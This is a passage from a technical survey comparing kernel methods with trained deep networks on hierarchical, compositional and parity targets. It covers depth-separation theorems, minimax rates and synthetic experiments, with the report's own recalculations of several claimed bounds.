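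(1/1000) · (d choose 2^(L−1)),

at least 99 per cent of these targets leave a squared error of order α_L²/(log d)^(2^(L+2)) or more. The weight α_L can be as large as d^(−0.001) without violating the network's guarantee. In that case no kernel method reaches an error of even d^(−0.01) with fewer examples than this, while the network reaches d^(−100) with a number polynomial in d.

The proof reduces the problem to parities. It writes each input entry as its size times its sign, x_i = |x_i|τ_i, and fixes the sizes. The target is then a polynomial in random signs, and its only term of degree p is the product of the p chosen signs. The counting argument applies to that product. The degree is 2^(L−1) instead of 2^L because the terms x_i² − 1 don't depend on the signs.

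At d = 100 the formula gives about 3,900 examples for L = 3 and 186 million for L = 4, but the theorem does not apply there. It assumes L ≤ (log log d)/100, which for L = 2 requires ln d to be at least e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The decreasing weights also become small only at extremely large d, since d^(−0.001) is still 0.986 at d = 10⁶. Allen-Zhu and Li prove similar bounds for regression on any fixed list of features. For a chain of several kernel regressions, each using the output of the last, they give reasons to expect failure but no proof. A fixed number of rounds still leaves a polynomial of growing degree in a number of variables that is a power of d, and more rounds would be affected by the uncorrected errors.

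Their experiments suggest that a similar correction happens in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained the first seven convolutional layers of a 34-layer ResNet, froze them and then trained the rest. Test accuracy was 70.6 per cent, against 79.4 per cent when all layers trained together. The weights of those seven layers had an average correlation of 0.96 between the two procedures, and of 0.05 with their random starting values. The correction was therefore small, as in the theorem, but it raised accuracy by nearly nine points.

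### Three theorems from 2026

Three results from 2026 each make a different assumption that removes the need for backward correction, so the network can be trained one layer at a time. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, adds intermediate labels to the training data. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, assume that a grammar generated the inputs. Ren, Wang and Lee again use random signs and products of them.

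| | Daniely | Ren, Dandi and colleagues | Ren, Wang and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Many labels, each a simple function of lower ones | The symbol at the root of a grammar tree | A sum of products of signs, built from shorter products |
| Labels in the training data | All levels | Top level only | Top level only |
| Input distribution | Any | The grammar's own | Uniform random signs |
| Number of levels | Any | log d or fewer | log₂ d in the main example |
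| What the designer knows | Number of levels, complexity of each step | How many symbols each symbol expands into | Number of terms, size of the smallest coefficient |

#### Intermediate labels given

In Daniely's setting, every example has n labels, such as "curved line", "wheel" and "car", each equal to +1 or −1. Some labels are simple functions of the input, and each of the others is a simple function of labels lower in the hierarchy. A simple function here is a polynomial threshold function, the sign of a polynomial with degree at most K and bounded coefficients. Any function of K bits has this form. The algorithm does not need to know which labels are low in the hierarchy.

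The network is residual, so each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's predictions. During training, each layer acts as a random features method applied to those predictions. The first layer predicts the lowest labels correctly, and the labels above them are then simple functions of values the network already computes.

A prediction of 0.2 has the right sign for a label of +1, but the next level's polynomial needs an input close to 1. Additional layers move the prediction closer to 1, because a layer of random features can approximate the function 1.5z − 0.5z³. Applying this function repeatedly to 0.2 gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995. The proof uses a block of such layers at every level.

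The depth of the hierarchy has no fixed limit. For any circuit of polynomial size, Daniely constructs a hierarchy that includes the circuit's output among its labels, and the network learns it with polynomially many examples. The extra labels are the outputs of the circuit's gates. The circuit could compute a cryptographic function, which is probably impossible to learn from its output alone, so the result depends heavily on these extra labels. Daniely weakens this requirement a little by replacing them with majority votes over random sets of gates. With enough random votes at each level, a learnable hierarchy exists with high probability.

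A single kernel regression on the top label cannot use the labels for the lower levels. If the top label is a product of four unknown entries out of thirty, the regression still needs at least 13,703 examples, by the counting bound, to explain half the label's variance on average. A learner that also has labels for the two pairwise products can search for each pair among 435 candidates, then multiply the two products. A chain of kernel regressions, one per level, could use the same labels, and Daniely's network is close to such a chain.

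The bounds are loose, as Daniely acknowledges. For quadratic threshold functions with n = d = 100 and coefficient norm 1, the general version of the theorem requires more than three million layers for each level, though fewer suffice when the polynomials tolerate larger errors in their inputs. The proof also uses a non-standard loss function. Daniely considers the supervision it requires a more serious limitation, because a photograph usually comes with one label instead of every label that applies to it.

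#### Intermediate labels hidden

A random hierarchy model generates the input from the label, which is a symbol at the root of a tree. One of m rules, picked at random, replaces the label with s new symbols. Each of these expands in the same way, and after L levels the bottom row is a string of d = s^L symbols. The learner receives only the string and the label.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with L layers learns the label from roughly m^L examples, without being given the intermediate symbols. Training starts with the layer nearest the input, which predicts the label from the first block of s symbols. The best prediction is the probability of each label given that block. Blocks from the same hidden symbol give the same probabilities, because the label affects a block only through that symbol. Blocks from different hidden symbols give different probabilities,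 except for rare choices of the rules. The layer's output therefore identifies the hidden symbol, and the next layer can treat it as an input symbol. Before each regression, a random features map turns these slightly noisy outputs into nearly orthogonal vectors.

At the bottom level, the probability lists of two different symbols are about m^(−L/2) apart. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in the number of samples n, so telling the symbols apart requires n of order m^L, multiplied by factors polynomial in the numbers of symbols, rules and levels.

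With m = 4 rules, s = 2 and L = 5, the strings have 32 symbols and m^L is 1,024. The 2024 paper that introduced the model conjectured that shallow methods need on the order of m^(s^L) examples, which is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ here. Each label can generate 4³¹, or 4.6 × 10¹⁸, different strings, so a shallow learner would have to see almost every string. The conjecture is based on heuristic arguments and experiments with trained networks. Only the m^L guarantee for the deep network has been proved.

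Once a block's identity is known, the label is independent of everything beneath the block, so no backward correction is needed. Unlike with the nested quadratics, the lower layer's features cannot pick up contributions from higher levels. The theorem assumes that no two symbols on a level can produce the same block, that every symbol has exactly m rules and that no possible block is very rare. Ren, Dandi and colleagues verify the condition on the probability lists for randomly drawn rules when the numbers of symbols and rules and the block length are all of order log d. The network's layers also group the symbols exactly as the tree does.

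#### Constant against logarithmic depth

Ren, Wang and Lee extend staircases by allowing each new product to combine several earlier ones, so the degree can double at every level. Their main example, the deep quadratic function, looks like this for d = 8:

f*(x) = (1/√3) · [ (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8)/2 + (x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8)/√2 + x_1x_2 ⋯ x_8 ].

For d = 2^L inputs there are L levels, and an arbitrary shuffle can rearrange the products before each pairing. Every level has the same share of the variance, whereas the weights in Allen-Zhu and Li decrease. Equal shares are possible because different products of signs are orthogonal, so a layer that forms only short products estimates their coefficients without distortion from the long ones.

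Each layer of the learner forms all products of up to two of its inputs, which are the original entries and the products that the previous layer kept. Coordinate descent then fits one coefficient at a time, sets it to zero if it is below a threshold, and passes the remaining products to the next layer. At d = 64 a layer tests 8,129 candidates, compared with 2⁶⁴ possible products. Fitting the coefficients in turn also removes duplicates, since a second copy of a product does not improve the fit. The theorem guarantees that a polynomial number of examples is enough, but for a deep quadratic function its bound is of order d¹⁰ examples per layer, or 10¹⁸ at d = 64.

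Kernels need far more examples than this procedure is likely to need. At d = 64, three of the six levels contain products of 8, 16 and 32 entries. Even for products of eight entries, there are 4.4 billion possibilities. The projection lemma implies that a kernel with a million examples leaves at least 49.9 per cent of the target's variance unexplained, on average over the shuffles.

Ren, Wang and Lee prove a lower bound for networks of constant depth, however they are trained. They replace each activation with a polynomial that matches it closely over the range of inputs it usually receives. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole network is then close to a polynomial whose degree is a power of log d, which is far below √d for large d. A deep quadratic function has at least a third of its variance in products of √d or more entries, and these are orthogonal to every polynomial of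 lower degree. The network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least 1/4 on a target of variance 1. A network with about log₂ d layers learns the same target to any accuracy, so the result separates constant from logarithmic depth for trained networks.

The argument relies on a polynomial approximation that works for tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU activations, but not for the ReLU, because of its kink. It also limits the spectral norm of every weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For two hidden layers the limit is below d^(1/4096), which is 1.003 at d = 10⁶. Standard initialisations keep this norm bounded as d grows, so the condition is reasonable for very large d, but the theorem has little bearing on networks of ordinary size. The deep learner also differs greatly from a network trained end to end, because it uses thresholds and built-in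 products.

### Separations in representation alone

Many older theorems on depth show that a deep network can express a function that a shallow one of reasonable size cannot, but they do not address whether training would find the deep network. Eldan and Shamir proved such a result in 2016 for depth 3 against depth 2, where depth 2 means one hidden layer. Telgarsky's sawtooth functions, which come up again in the section on minimax rates, give a separation between networks of growing depth and much shallower ones. Until 2026, no one had proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower one was at least 3.

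Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each k ≥ 2 there is a function with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1 that a ReLU network of depth k + 1 computes exactly with width of order d⁴. Any network of depth k whose width is at most

2^d / (2d(k − 1))

has a squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. At d = 100 and k = 3 that is a width of about 3 × 10²⁷.

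The result relies on inputs whose distance from the origin is exponential in d, and shrinking them to a normal scale makes the function exponentially steep. Safran explains why this may be hard to avoid. Vardi and Shamir showed that for k ≥ 4, proving an exponential separation between depth k and some larger fixed depth, with a regular target and distribution, would settle long-open questions about threshold circuits. For depth 2, the theorem of Hsu, Sanford and colleagues on random ReLUs rules out such a separation when the inputs are uniform on a cube and the Lipschitz constant and accuracy stay fixed.

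For k = 2, Safran's bound applies to random ReLU features predictors, however their output weights are chosen, because these predictors are depth-2 networks. It does not cover kernels in general, whose predictors need not be small ReLU networks. It also does not show that the deeper network has any advantage in learning, since a function that is exponentially steep on inputs of normal size may be as hard for gradient descent to learn as a rapidly oscillating neuron.

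## Minimax rates for compositional functions in fixed dimension

The theorems so far let the dimension d grow and count examples in powers of d. Statisticians usually fix d and study how fast the error falls as the number of examples n grows. They observe noisy labels y_i = f*(x_i) + ξ_i at inputs spread over the cube [0, 1]^d and assume only that f* belongs to some class of functions. The minimax rate of the class is how fast the worst-case squared error over the class shrinks with n under the best possible estimator. This estimator may use unlimited computing time, and the constants in front of the rate may depend on d in any way.

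The minimax rate for squared error over all functions of smoothness β is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Smoothness 1 means Lipschitz, and smoothness 2 means, roughly, bounded second derivatives. For β ≤ 1, a local average attains the rate. Function values in a window of side h differ by up to about h^β, so averaging the labels there gives a squared bias of up to about h^(2β). The window holds about nh^d examples, so the variance is about 1/(nh^d). Setting the two equal gives h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) and hence the rate. For β = 2 and d = 100, the rate is n^(−4/104), so a squared error of 0.01 takes 10^52 examples if the constant is 1.

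### A rate set by the hardest component

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out the rate for compositions f* = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_0. Each component of g_i depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness β_i. Its effective smoothness is

β_i* = β_i · min(β_(i+1), 1) · … · min(β_q, 1),

and the rate, up to logarithmic factors, is

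φ_n = max_i n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

The factors min(β, 1) describe how an error in an inner function passes through the functions applied after it. A Lipschitz function, however smooth, multiplies an error δ by at most a constant. A function of smoothness 1/2, such as √z near zero, can turn δ into √δ.

Take a tree of seven functions of two variables each:

f*(x) = r( u(p_1(x_1, x_2), p_2(x_3, x_4)), v(p_3(x_5, x_6), p_4(x_7, x_8)) ).

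If all seven functions have smoothness 2, so does f*, and the rate for general functions of eight variables is n^(−4/12) = n^(−1/3). The compositional rate is n^(−4/(4+2)) = n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a squared error of 0.01 takes a million examples at the general rate and a thousand at the compositional rate. The compositional exponent is still 2/3 for a tree over 100 variables. If the root r has only smoothness 1/2, the rate for the six functions below it drops to n^(−1/2). The root's rate is n^(−1/3), which determines the error because it is the slowest.

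A component with many inputs does not slow the minimax rate if it is smooth enough. In h(f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d)), the sum has d inputs but is infinitely smooth, so when h and the f_i are Lipschitz, the rate is n^(−2/3) for every d. The rate is also n^(−2/3) for a single-index target with a Lipschitz link.

Schmidt-Hieber proved that no estimator converges faster than φ_n, provided that no function has more inputs than the layers before it supply. He also proved that a sparse ReLU network fitted by least squares attains φ_n up to a factor of log³ n. The network has about log n layers, about nφ_n log n non-zero weights and no weight larger than 1 in absolute value. For the tree with a million examples, the formula gives on the order of 1,400 non-zero weights. The designer has to set this number, which depends on the smoothness of the unknown functions.

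In practice, a function may depend on its input only approximately through a few numbers. Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, studied functions g(Ax + Δh(x)), where A maps the input to k numbers and Δh is a nonlinear correction of size ε. The paper's bound on the complexity of this class has a term for the kd entries of A, a term for a function of k variables and a term for a function of d variables. The last term shrinks with ε and is negligible only when ε is small compared with the required accuracy.

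### Linear estimators and convex hulls

A linear estimator predicts f̂(x) = Σ_i y_i φ_i(x), where the functions φ_i may depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel and penalty has this form, and so do local averages and splines. Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, explained why such estimators lag on compositional classes. The error of a linear estimator at x is

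f̂(x) − f*(x) = Σ_i ξ_i φ_i(x) + [Σ_i f*(x_i) φ_i(x) − f*(x)].

Suppose a linear estimator estimates f* = t f_1 + (1 − t) f_2, with t between 0 and 1. For the same inputs and noise, its error on f* is t times its error on f_1 plus 1 − t times its error on f_2. Because squaring is convex, its expected squared error on f* is at most the larger of its expected squared errors on f_1 and f_2. Its worst-case expected squared error over a class therefore equals that over the class's convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the class's members and the limits of those averages. A linear estimator that achieves some rate on a small class must achieve the same rate on the whole hull, which can be very large.

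One example is the class of step functions on [0, 1] with a single jump at an unknown place. Every function that increases from 0 to 1 is an average of such steps, and with steps of both signs the convex hull contains every function of bounded total variation. Hayakawa and Suzuki combined this with a known lower bound for that larger class to show that no linear estimator beats the rate n^(−1/2) in squared error on functions with a single jump. The best-fitting deep network reaches n^(−1) up to logarithms. With 10,000 examples, these rates give errors of about 0.01 and 0.0001. A local average has the slower rate because blurring the jump over a width h adds a squared error of about h, while the variance is 1/(nh), so the best choice is h = n^(−1/2). A method that searches for the jump locates it to within about 1/n. Since there is only one input variable, this disadvantage of kernels does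 not depend on high dimension.

Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, had earlier treated functions of D variables that are smooth inside several regions and may jump between them. With smoothness β inside the regions and smoothness α for their boundaries, the minimax rate is

max( n^(−2β/(2β+D)), n^(−α/(α+D−1)) ),

and least squares over ReLU networks attains it up to logarithms. For D = 2 and α = β = 2 both terms are n^(−2/3), while a local average reaches only n^(−1/3). Imaizumi and Fukumizu took the failure of linear estimators from an older result in statistics, and the convex hull explains it. Their corollary covers all α and β, which is too broad. If β is below 1/2 and the boundaries are smooth, the rough interior dominates the error, and a local average already attains the optimal rate.

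The hull of the neurons ±aσ(⟨w, x⟩ + b) with bounded a, meaning the set of their weighted averages, consists of the two-layer networks whose output weights have a bounded sum of absolute values. A linear estimator's worst error on a single neuron is therefore as large as its worst error over all of these networks, of any width.

Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, applied the argument to functions h(⟨w, x⟩ + b) of one unknown direction, where h has smoothness β > 1 in an averaged sense that allows occasional sharp changes. For large d, they obtained

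- linear estimators: no faster than n^(−(2β+d)/(2β+2d)),
- best-fitting network: n^(−2β/(2β+1)), up to logarithms.

At β = 2 and d = 100, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.8. The linear bound is never slower than n^(−1/2), so the gap looks modest.

Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, obtained a similar bound for Gaussian process regression, whose posterior mean is a kernel ridge predictor. They considered functions h(g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d)) where h and every g_i are bounded by 1 and have Lipschitz constant at most 1. On this class, the squared error of any Gaussian process falls no faster than n^(−(2+d)/(2+2d)), which is slower than the minimax rate of n^(−2/3) when d ≥ 3. For Gaussian processes built on wavelets, they proved a much slower rate of n^(−2/(2+d)), and they left open whether the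 curse of dimensionality affects every Gaussian process in this way.

### A slower rate from counting

The projection lemma applies to linear estimators as it does to kernels, and with the cosine waves behind Barron's theorem it gives a stronger bound in high dimensions (this report's calculation). Let the entries of k be whole numbers from 0 to R, and take

f_k(x) = cos(2π⟨k, x⟩)/(2πR).

Each f_k belongs to the class of Giordano and colleagues, with g_i(x_i) = k_i x_i/R and h(z) = cos(2πRz)/(2πR). The (R + 1)^d waves are orthogonal, and each has a mean square of at least 1/(8π²R²). Choose the smallest R for which (R + 1)^d is at least 2n. Any n functions then miss at least half of the waves' variance on average, so the worst squared error is at least

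1/(16π²R²) ≥ (2n)^(−2/d)/(16π²).

At d = 10 the exponent is 0.2, compared with 0.55 in the bound for general Gaussian processes. For regression from n sampled inputs, every Gaussian process therefore suffers from the dimension. (Giordano and colleagues proved their bound in a continuous version of the problem, where the predictor is not confined to n functions.)

Scaling down the same waves until they have smoothness β shows that a linear estimator's rate for functions of one direction is no faster than n^(−2β/d). At β = 2 and d = 100 this is n^(−0.04), almost the same as the minimax rate for arbitrary functions of 100 variables with that smoothness, n^(−4/104). A linear estimator therefore gains almost nothing from the target depending on only one direction. The bound still holds when the penalty is tuned on the labels, but the convex-hull argument does not, because the tuned predictor is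 no longer linear in the labels.

### The best-fitting network

All the network rates above are for the network that fits the training data best within its class. Let Δ_n be the expected gap between a procedure's training error and the smallest training error in the class. Schmidt-Hieber proves that if Δ_n exceeds φ_n log³ n by a large enough constant factor, the test error is of order Δ_n. A trained network therefore attains the rate only if its training error is nearly the global minimum. Imaizumi and Fukumizu include a similar term in their bound, Hayakawa and Suzuki assume ideal optimisation, and Suzuki and Nitanda note that their limit on the number of non-zero weights makes fitting the network a combinatorial problem.

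Fixing d also hides how much computation the search over directions takes. A grid over all directions has size exponential in d, but it counts as feasible when d is constant. The link z² exp(−z²), which is hard for gradient methods, has the same minimax rate as any other smooth link. These theorems therefore prove that the labels contain enough information and that linear estimators cannot use it, but they do not prove that gradient descent can use it.

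### Deep equals shallow

A deep network trained lazily is still a kernel method, so the lower bounds apply to it. In high dimensions, depth does not change the limiting error, although one might expect a deep kernel to suit compositions better than a shallow one. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proves a similar result for fixed d and inputs on the unit sphere.

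Let t = 1 − ⟨x, x′⟩, which is half the squared distance between the inputs. Bietti and Bach showed that the behaviour of a kernel near t = 0 (and near the opposite point of the sphere) determines how fast its eigenvalues fall. If the first term that is not a whole power of t is t^ν, the eigenvalue for polynomials of degree k falls like k^(−(d+2ν−1)), except that one parity of k can fall faster. For the ReLU NTK the building blocks are

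κ_0(1 − t) ≈ 1 − (√2/π)√t and κ_1(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t.

Each new layer replaces the current NTK Θ by Θ · κ_0(Σ) + κ_1(Σ), where Σ is the random-features kernel of the layers below. Since Σ is 1 − t to leading order at every depth, each layer contributes another multiple of √t. With L layers the total coefficient of √t is

−(√2/π) · L(L − 1)/2.

Depth changes this coefficient but not the exponent ν = 1/2, so the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d) at every depth. Two kernels whose eigenvalues agree up to constant factors have the same function space H, with norms that differ by at most a constant factor. For the ReLU NTK, H contains roughly the functions with d/2 square-integrable derivatives. The one exception is the two-layer network without biases, whose kernel has zero eigenvalues at odd degrees k ≥ 3.

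The term √t is proportional to the distance ‖x − x′‖, so the kernel has a pointed peak where the two inputs coincide. The Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖) has the same kind of peak and therefore the same function space. So lazy training of a fifty-layer fully connected ReLU network fits functions from the same space as the Laplace kernel, which involves no network. The constants depend on depth, so networks of different depths can still have different errors at a given n.

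### Convolutional kernels and local targets

The result covers fully connected networks. A convolutional network computes each hidden value from a patch of neighbouring inputs, and its NTK keeps some of this structure. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2023) analyses deep convolutional networks with non-overlapping patches. Each hidden layer l combines patches into larger blocks with d_l effective variables. NTK eigenfunctions that depend on a single block of layer l have eigenvalues that fall like k^(−1−d_l), where k is now the frequency. For a fully connected kernel on the same inputs, the exponent depends on the total number of variables, even for an eigenfunction that depends on only one of them.

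Suppose the input has 64 numbers in 32 pairs, each pair normalised to length 1, so that one angle describes each pair. Let the target have two square-integrable derivatives and depend on two neighbouring pairs in the same block. With n examples, the convolutional kernel with the best penalty is guaranteed an error of order n^(−0.58), while the fully connected kernel is guaranteed n^(−0.11). If all constants equal 1, an error of 0.01 takes about 2,800 examples with the convolutional kernel and 10^18 with the fully connected kernel.

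This advantage comes from the designer's choice of which inputs count as neighbours. If the two relevant pairs are at opposite ends of the input, the smallest block containing both is the entire input, and the guaranteed rate is again n^(−0.11).

Cagnetta and colleagues also studied hierarchical targets that use the whole input, generated by an infinitely wide convolutional network at random initialisation. They proved that no method learns these targets faster than n^(−3/D), where D is the effective dimension of the whole input. The slow rate comes from the targets and not from a weakness of kernels, because each target is a draw from a Gaussian process and the best possible method is regression with that process's own kernel. The layers of the random network pass infinitely many values to one another, whereas a composition such as g(h_1(x_1, x_2), h_2(x_3, x_4)) passes on one number per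 block.

Cagnetta and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that convolutional kernels fail on compositions of scalar functions, but they leave the question open. On the cube, the counting bound settles the worst case for Lipschitz functions. A tree can compute ⟨k, x⟩/R by adding one pair at a time and apply the cosine at the root, so the class contains the waves above. No fixed kernel, convolutional or not, learns all of these compositions faster than order n^(−2/d), whereas the minimax rate for trees of two-variable Lipschitz functions is n^(−1/2).

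### The sawtooth

In one dimension, depth can create complexity without any help from the number of inputs. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, studied Telgarsky's sawtooth. The tent function

τ(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Composing it with itself L times gives g_L, which has 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers of two neurons computes it exactly.

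Reflecting g_L turns it into a function on the circle, where the NTK has the sines and cosines as eigenfunctions. The eigenvalue at frequency k is of order D²/k² for a kernel of depth D. Ganguli and Constantinescu checked this numerically at depths 2, 3, 5 and 10 and found exponents between −1.98 and −1.99. The sawtooth has 98.6 per cent of its variance at the single frequency K = 2^L. (Their paper gives 2^(L−1), which affects only constants.)

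They claim that kernel ridge regression needs at least order 4^L/D² examples to learn g_L to a fixed accuracy. Their proof has three steps:

1. The squared norm of g_L in the kernel's space is of order K²/D², or 4^L/D².
2. The worst squared error over all functions with norm at most R′ is at least of order R′²/n.
3. Setting R′ to the norm of g_L gives the claim.

The third step does not follow. A worst-case bound over a ball implies that some function in the ball is hard to learn, but that function need not be g_L. The second step is also too strong for this kernel. On the circle, the ball contains the functions whose derivative has a mean square up to order 4^L. The standard minimax error for that class is of order (2^L σ²/n)^(2/3) for noise of variance σ², so a fixed accuracy requires a sample size n of order 2^L.

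A direct calculation for g_L gives the same order. This is this report's calculation, and it relies on the equation for the effective penalty ν that gave the kernel errors for a single ReLU neuron. With eigenvalues D²/k² at k = ±1, ±2, …, the equation is

n = λ/ν + Σ_k 1/(1 + νk²/D²) ≈ λ/ν + πD/√ν.

Since λ cannot be negative, ν is at least (πD/n)². The fraction ξ/(ξ + ν) that kernel ridge regression recovers at frequency K = 2^L is therefore at most

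1/(1 + (π2^L/n)²).

This fraction reaches one half only when n is at least π2^L, regardless of the kernel's depth D. This is because the kernel gives every lower frequency a larger eigenvalue, so it cannot fit frequency 2^L without also fitting the roughly 2 · 2^L sines and cosines below it.

Noise does not change how the required sample size scales with L. If λ is set so that ν equals the eigenvalue at frequency K, the squared bias is about a quarter of the target's variance. The effective dimension, the sum over k in the equation, is π2^L. The variance of the prediction is about πσ²2^L/(2n), so n of order σ²2^L keeps it small. A smaller bias requires n to be larger by factors that depend on the accuracy but not on L.

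Ganguli and Constantinescu assume noise variance of order R² and bound the minimax error over all networks of depth L, width w and total weight norm R by L²w²R²/n, up to logarithmic factors. For the sawtooth, w is 2 and R is 6L, so the best-fitting network needs at most order L⁴ examples. The same noise multiplies the kernel's 2^L examples by a factor of order L². The kernel therefore needs 2^L/L² times as many examples as the network, which is the square root of the ratio they report, 4^L/L⁴.

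| Composition depth L | Peaks | Ratio claimed, 4^L/L⁴ | Ratio from the direct calculation, 2^L/L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 128 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 810 | 28 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.9 million | 2,600 |

The gap still grows exponentially in L, but more slowly. It applies to the NTK and to other kernels whose eigenvalues decay in the same way, such as the Laplace kernel, but not to a kernel designed for the frequency 2^L. The comparison again uses the best-fitting network, which gradient descent failed to find in the paper's training runs from L = 5 onwards.

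Ganguli and Constantinescu also proved that composition alone does not produce a gap. If the target has no frequency above a constant K, and a network whose size and weights are polynomial in K computes it, then the NTK and the best-fitting network both need a number of examples polynomial in K. The NTK can therefore easily learn a composition of many layers if the resulting function varies slowly. The exponential gap requires a target that a small network can compute but that oscillates much faster than the functions the kernel learns most easily.

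## Controlled experiments on synthetic targets

Most of the theorems leave out constants or let d go to infinity, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between kernels and networks appears at problem sizes that fit on a computer. Experimenters can check this by choosing a target function, drawing inputs at random and training both methods on the same labels. They also know the target's variance, which is the squared error of the best constant prediction.

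### Polynomials on the sphere

Ghorbani and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and labelled them with one of two polynomials. The quadratic adds the squares of the first d/2 coordinates and subtracts the squares of the rest. The cubic is the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates. They fitted random features and NTK features by least squares and measured the error on 1,500 fresh inputs as a fraction of the constant predictor's error.

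On the quadratic, random features did no better than a constant in 20, 30, 50 or 100 variables. NTK features learned the quadratic in 30 and 50 variables, with an error that fell towards zero as the number of examples grew, but did no better than a constant on the cubic. The theorem on networks that stay near their starting point predicts this pattern, since NTK features can fit polynomials one degree higher than random features can. The runs do not show how many neurons are needed to fit the next degree, so they cannot test the power of d in the theorem.

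The network that fit the cubic was the one whose inner weights Ghorbani and colleagues chose using knowledge of the target. They note that fitting its output weights is itself a random features regression, with inner weights drawn from a distribution tailored to the target. The run therefore also shows that a fixed-feature method can fit the cubic with the right features.

Kernel experiments stay small because an exact solution needs the n × n matrix of similarities between samples, and n has to grow like a high power of d before the kernel succeeds. Tabanelli and colleagues tested their spectral method on a composition of two quadratics but did not run a kernel for comparison. The d⁴ figure for kernels on that target comes from theory, and at d = 80 it is about 41 million samples.

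### A single neuron

Wojtowytsch and E did train the inner weights. Their target was the single neuron max(0, x_1), with inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. They compared a two-layer ReLU network with a random feature model, each with 1,500 neurons and 10,000 training examples, and estimated the test error on 50,000 fresh inputs. They scaled the network's sum over neurons by 1/N, which lets the weights move far during training.

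The network's error fell roughly as 1/t² with training time t, at about the same speed in every dimension d and if anything faster in higher ones. The random features model learned much more slowly as d grew. Training and test errors stayed close, so overfitting does not explain the difference. Wojtowytsch and E attribute the difference to the output weights. To reproduce the target, the random features model has to put nearly all its weight on the few neurons that happen to point along the first axis, and the share of such neurons shrinks quickly as d grows.

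This experiment measures the speed of gradient descent, though, not the number of examples or features that each method needs. A random features model has a convex loss, so solving the least-squares problem directly would give its best fit, but the paper does not report that solution. The experiment also does not test Yehudai and Shamir's exponential lower bound. For a neuron with a weight vector of length 1, like the one used here, that bound applies only when the required error shrinks like 1/d⁶, and the experiment did not require such high accuracy.

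### Sparse parities

Ganguli and Constantinescu compared a kernel method with a neural network on the product of the first k entries of an input with d random signs. The network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and was trained with full-batch Adam. The kernel was the NTK of a four-layer network, with the ridge penalty fixed at 10⁻⁴. Each error is the median of three runs on 5,000 test inputs, and a constant prediction has an error of 1. The table also lists the counting argument's lower bound on any kernel's average error, which is 1 − n/N for N possible parities.

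| d | k | Examples n | Floor for any kernel | NTK | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 6.8 × 10⁻² |

With 10,000 examples, the network learned the parity of four entries out of thirty almost perfectly, while the NTK learned nothing. Ganguli and Constantinescu write that the NTK stays at the baseline throughout, but it explained about a quarter of the variance with k = 3 and 5,000 examples.

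The result in that row also depends heavily on the choice of kernel. The kernel that sums χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) over all sets S of k entries, where χ_S is the parity of the entries in S, depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩, as the NTK does on these inputs. With a penalty near zero, its average error equals the floor in the table. For k = 3 and d = 30 it has 4,060 unknown coefficients, so 5,000 noiseless examples determine the parity exactly, and the gap in that row disappears. If k is unknown, the user can try k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 on held-out labels. With k = 4 and 10,000 examples, changing the kernel cannot close the gap in this way, because a kernel with error below 0.64 on this parity has to do worse on others.

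The network's success is informative because the lower bounds on kernels do not imply it. For k = 4 and d = 30, the sampling noise with 5,000 examples is about 1.4 per cent, well above the typical correlation between the parity and the gradient of any one weight. Training still succeeded, presumably because it combined thousands of weights and reused the same examples at every step. Ganguli and Constantinescu cite a theorem in support, but it covers only the product of two entries. The network also has limits, since its error was still 0.068 at d = 50 and k = 4.

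### Targets on which the kernel does as well or better

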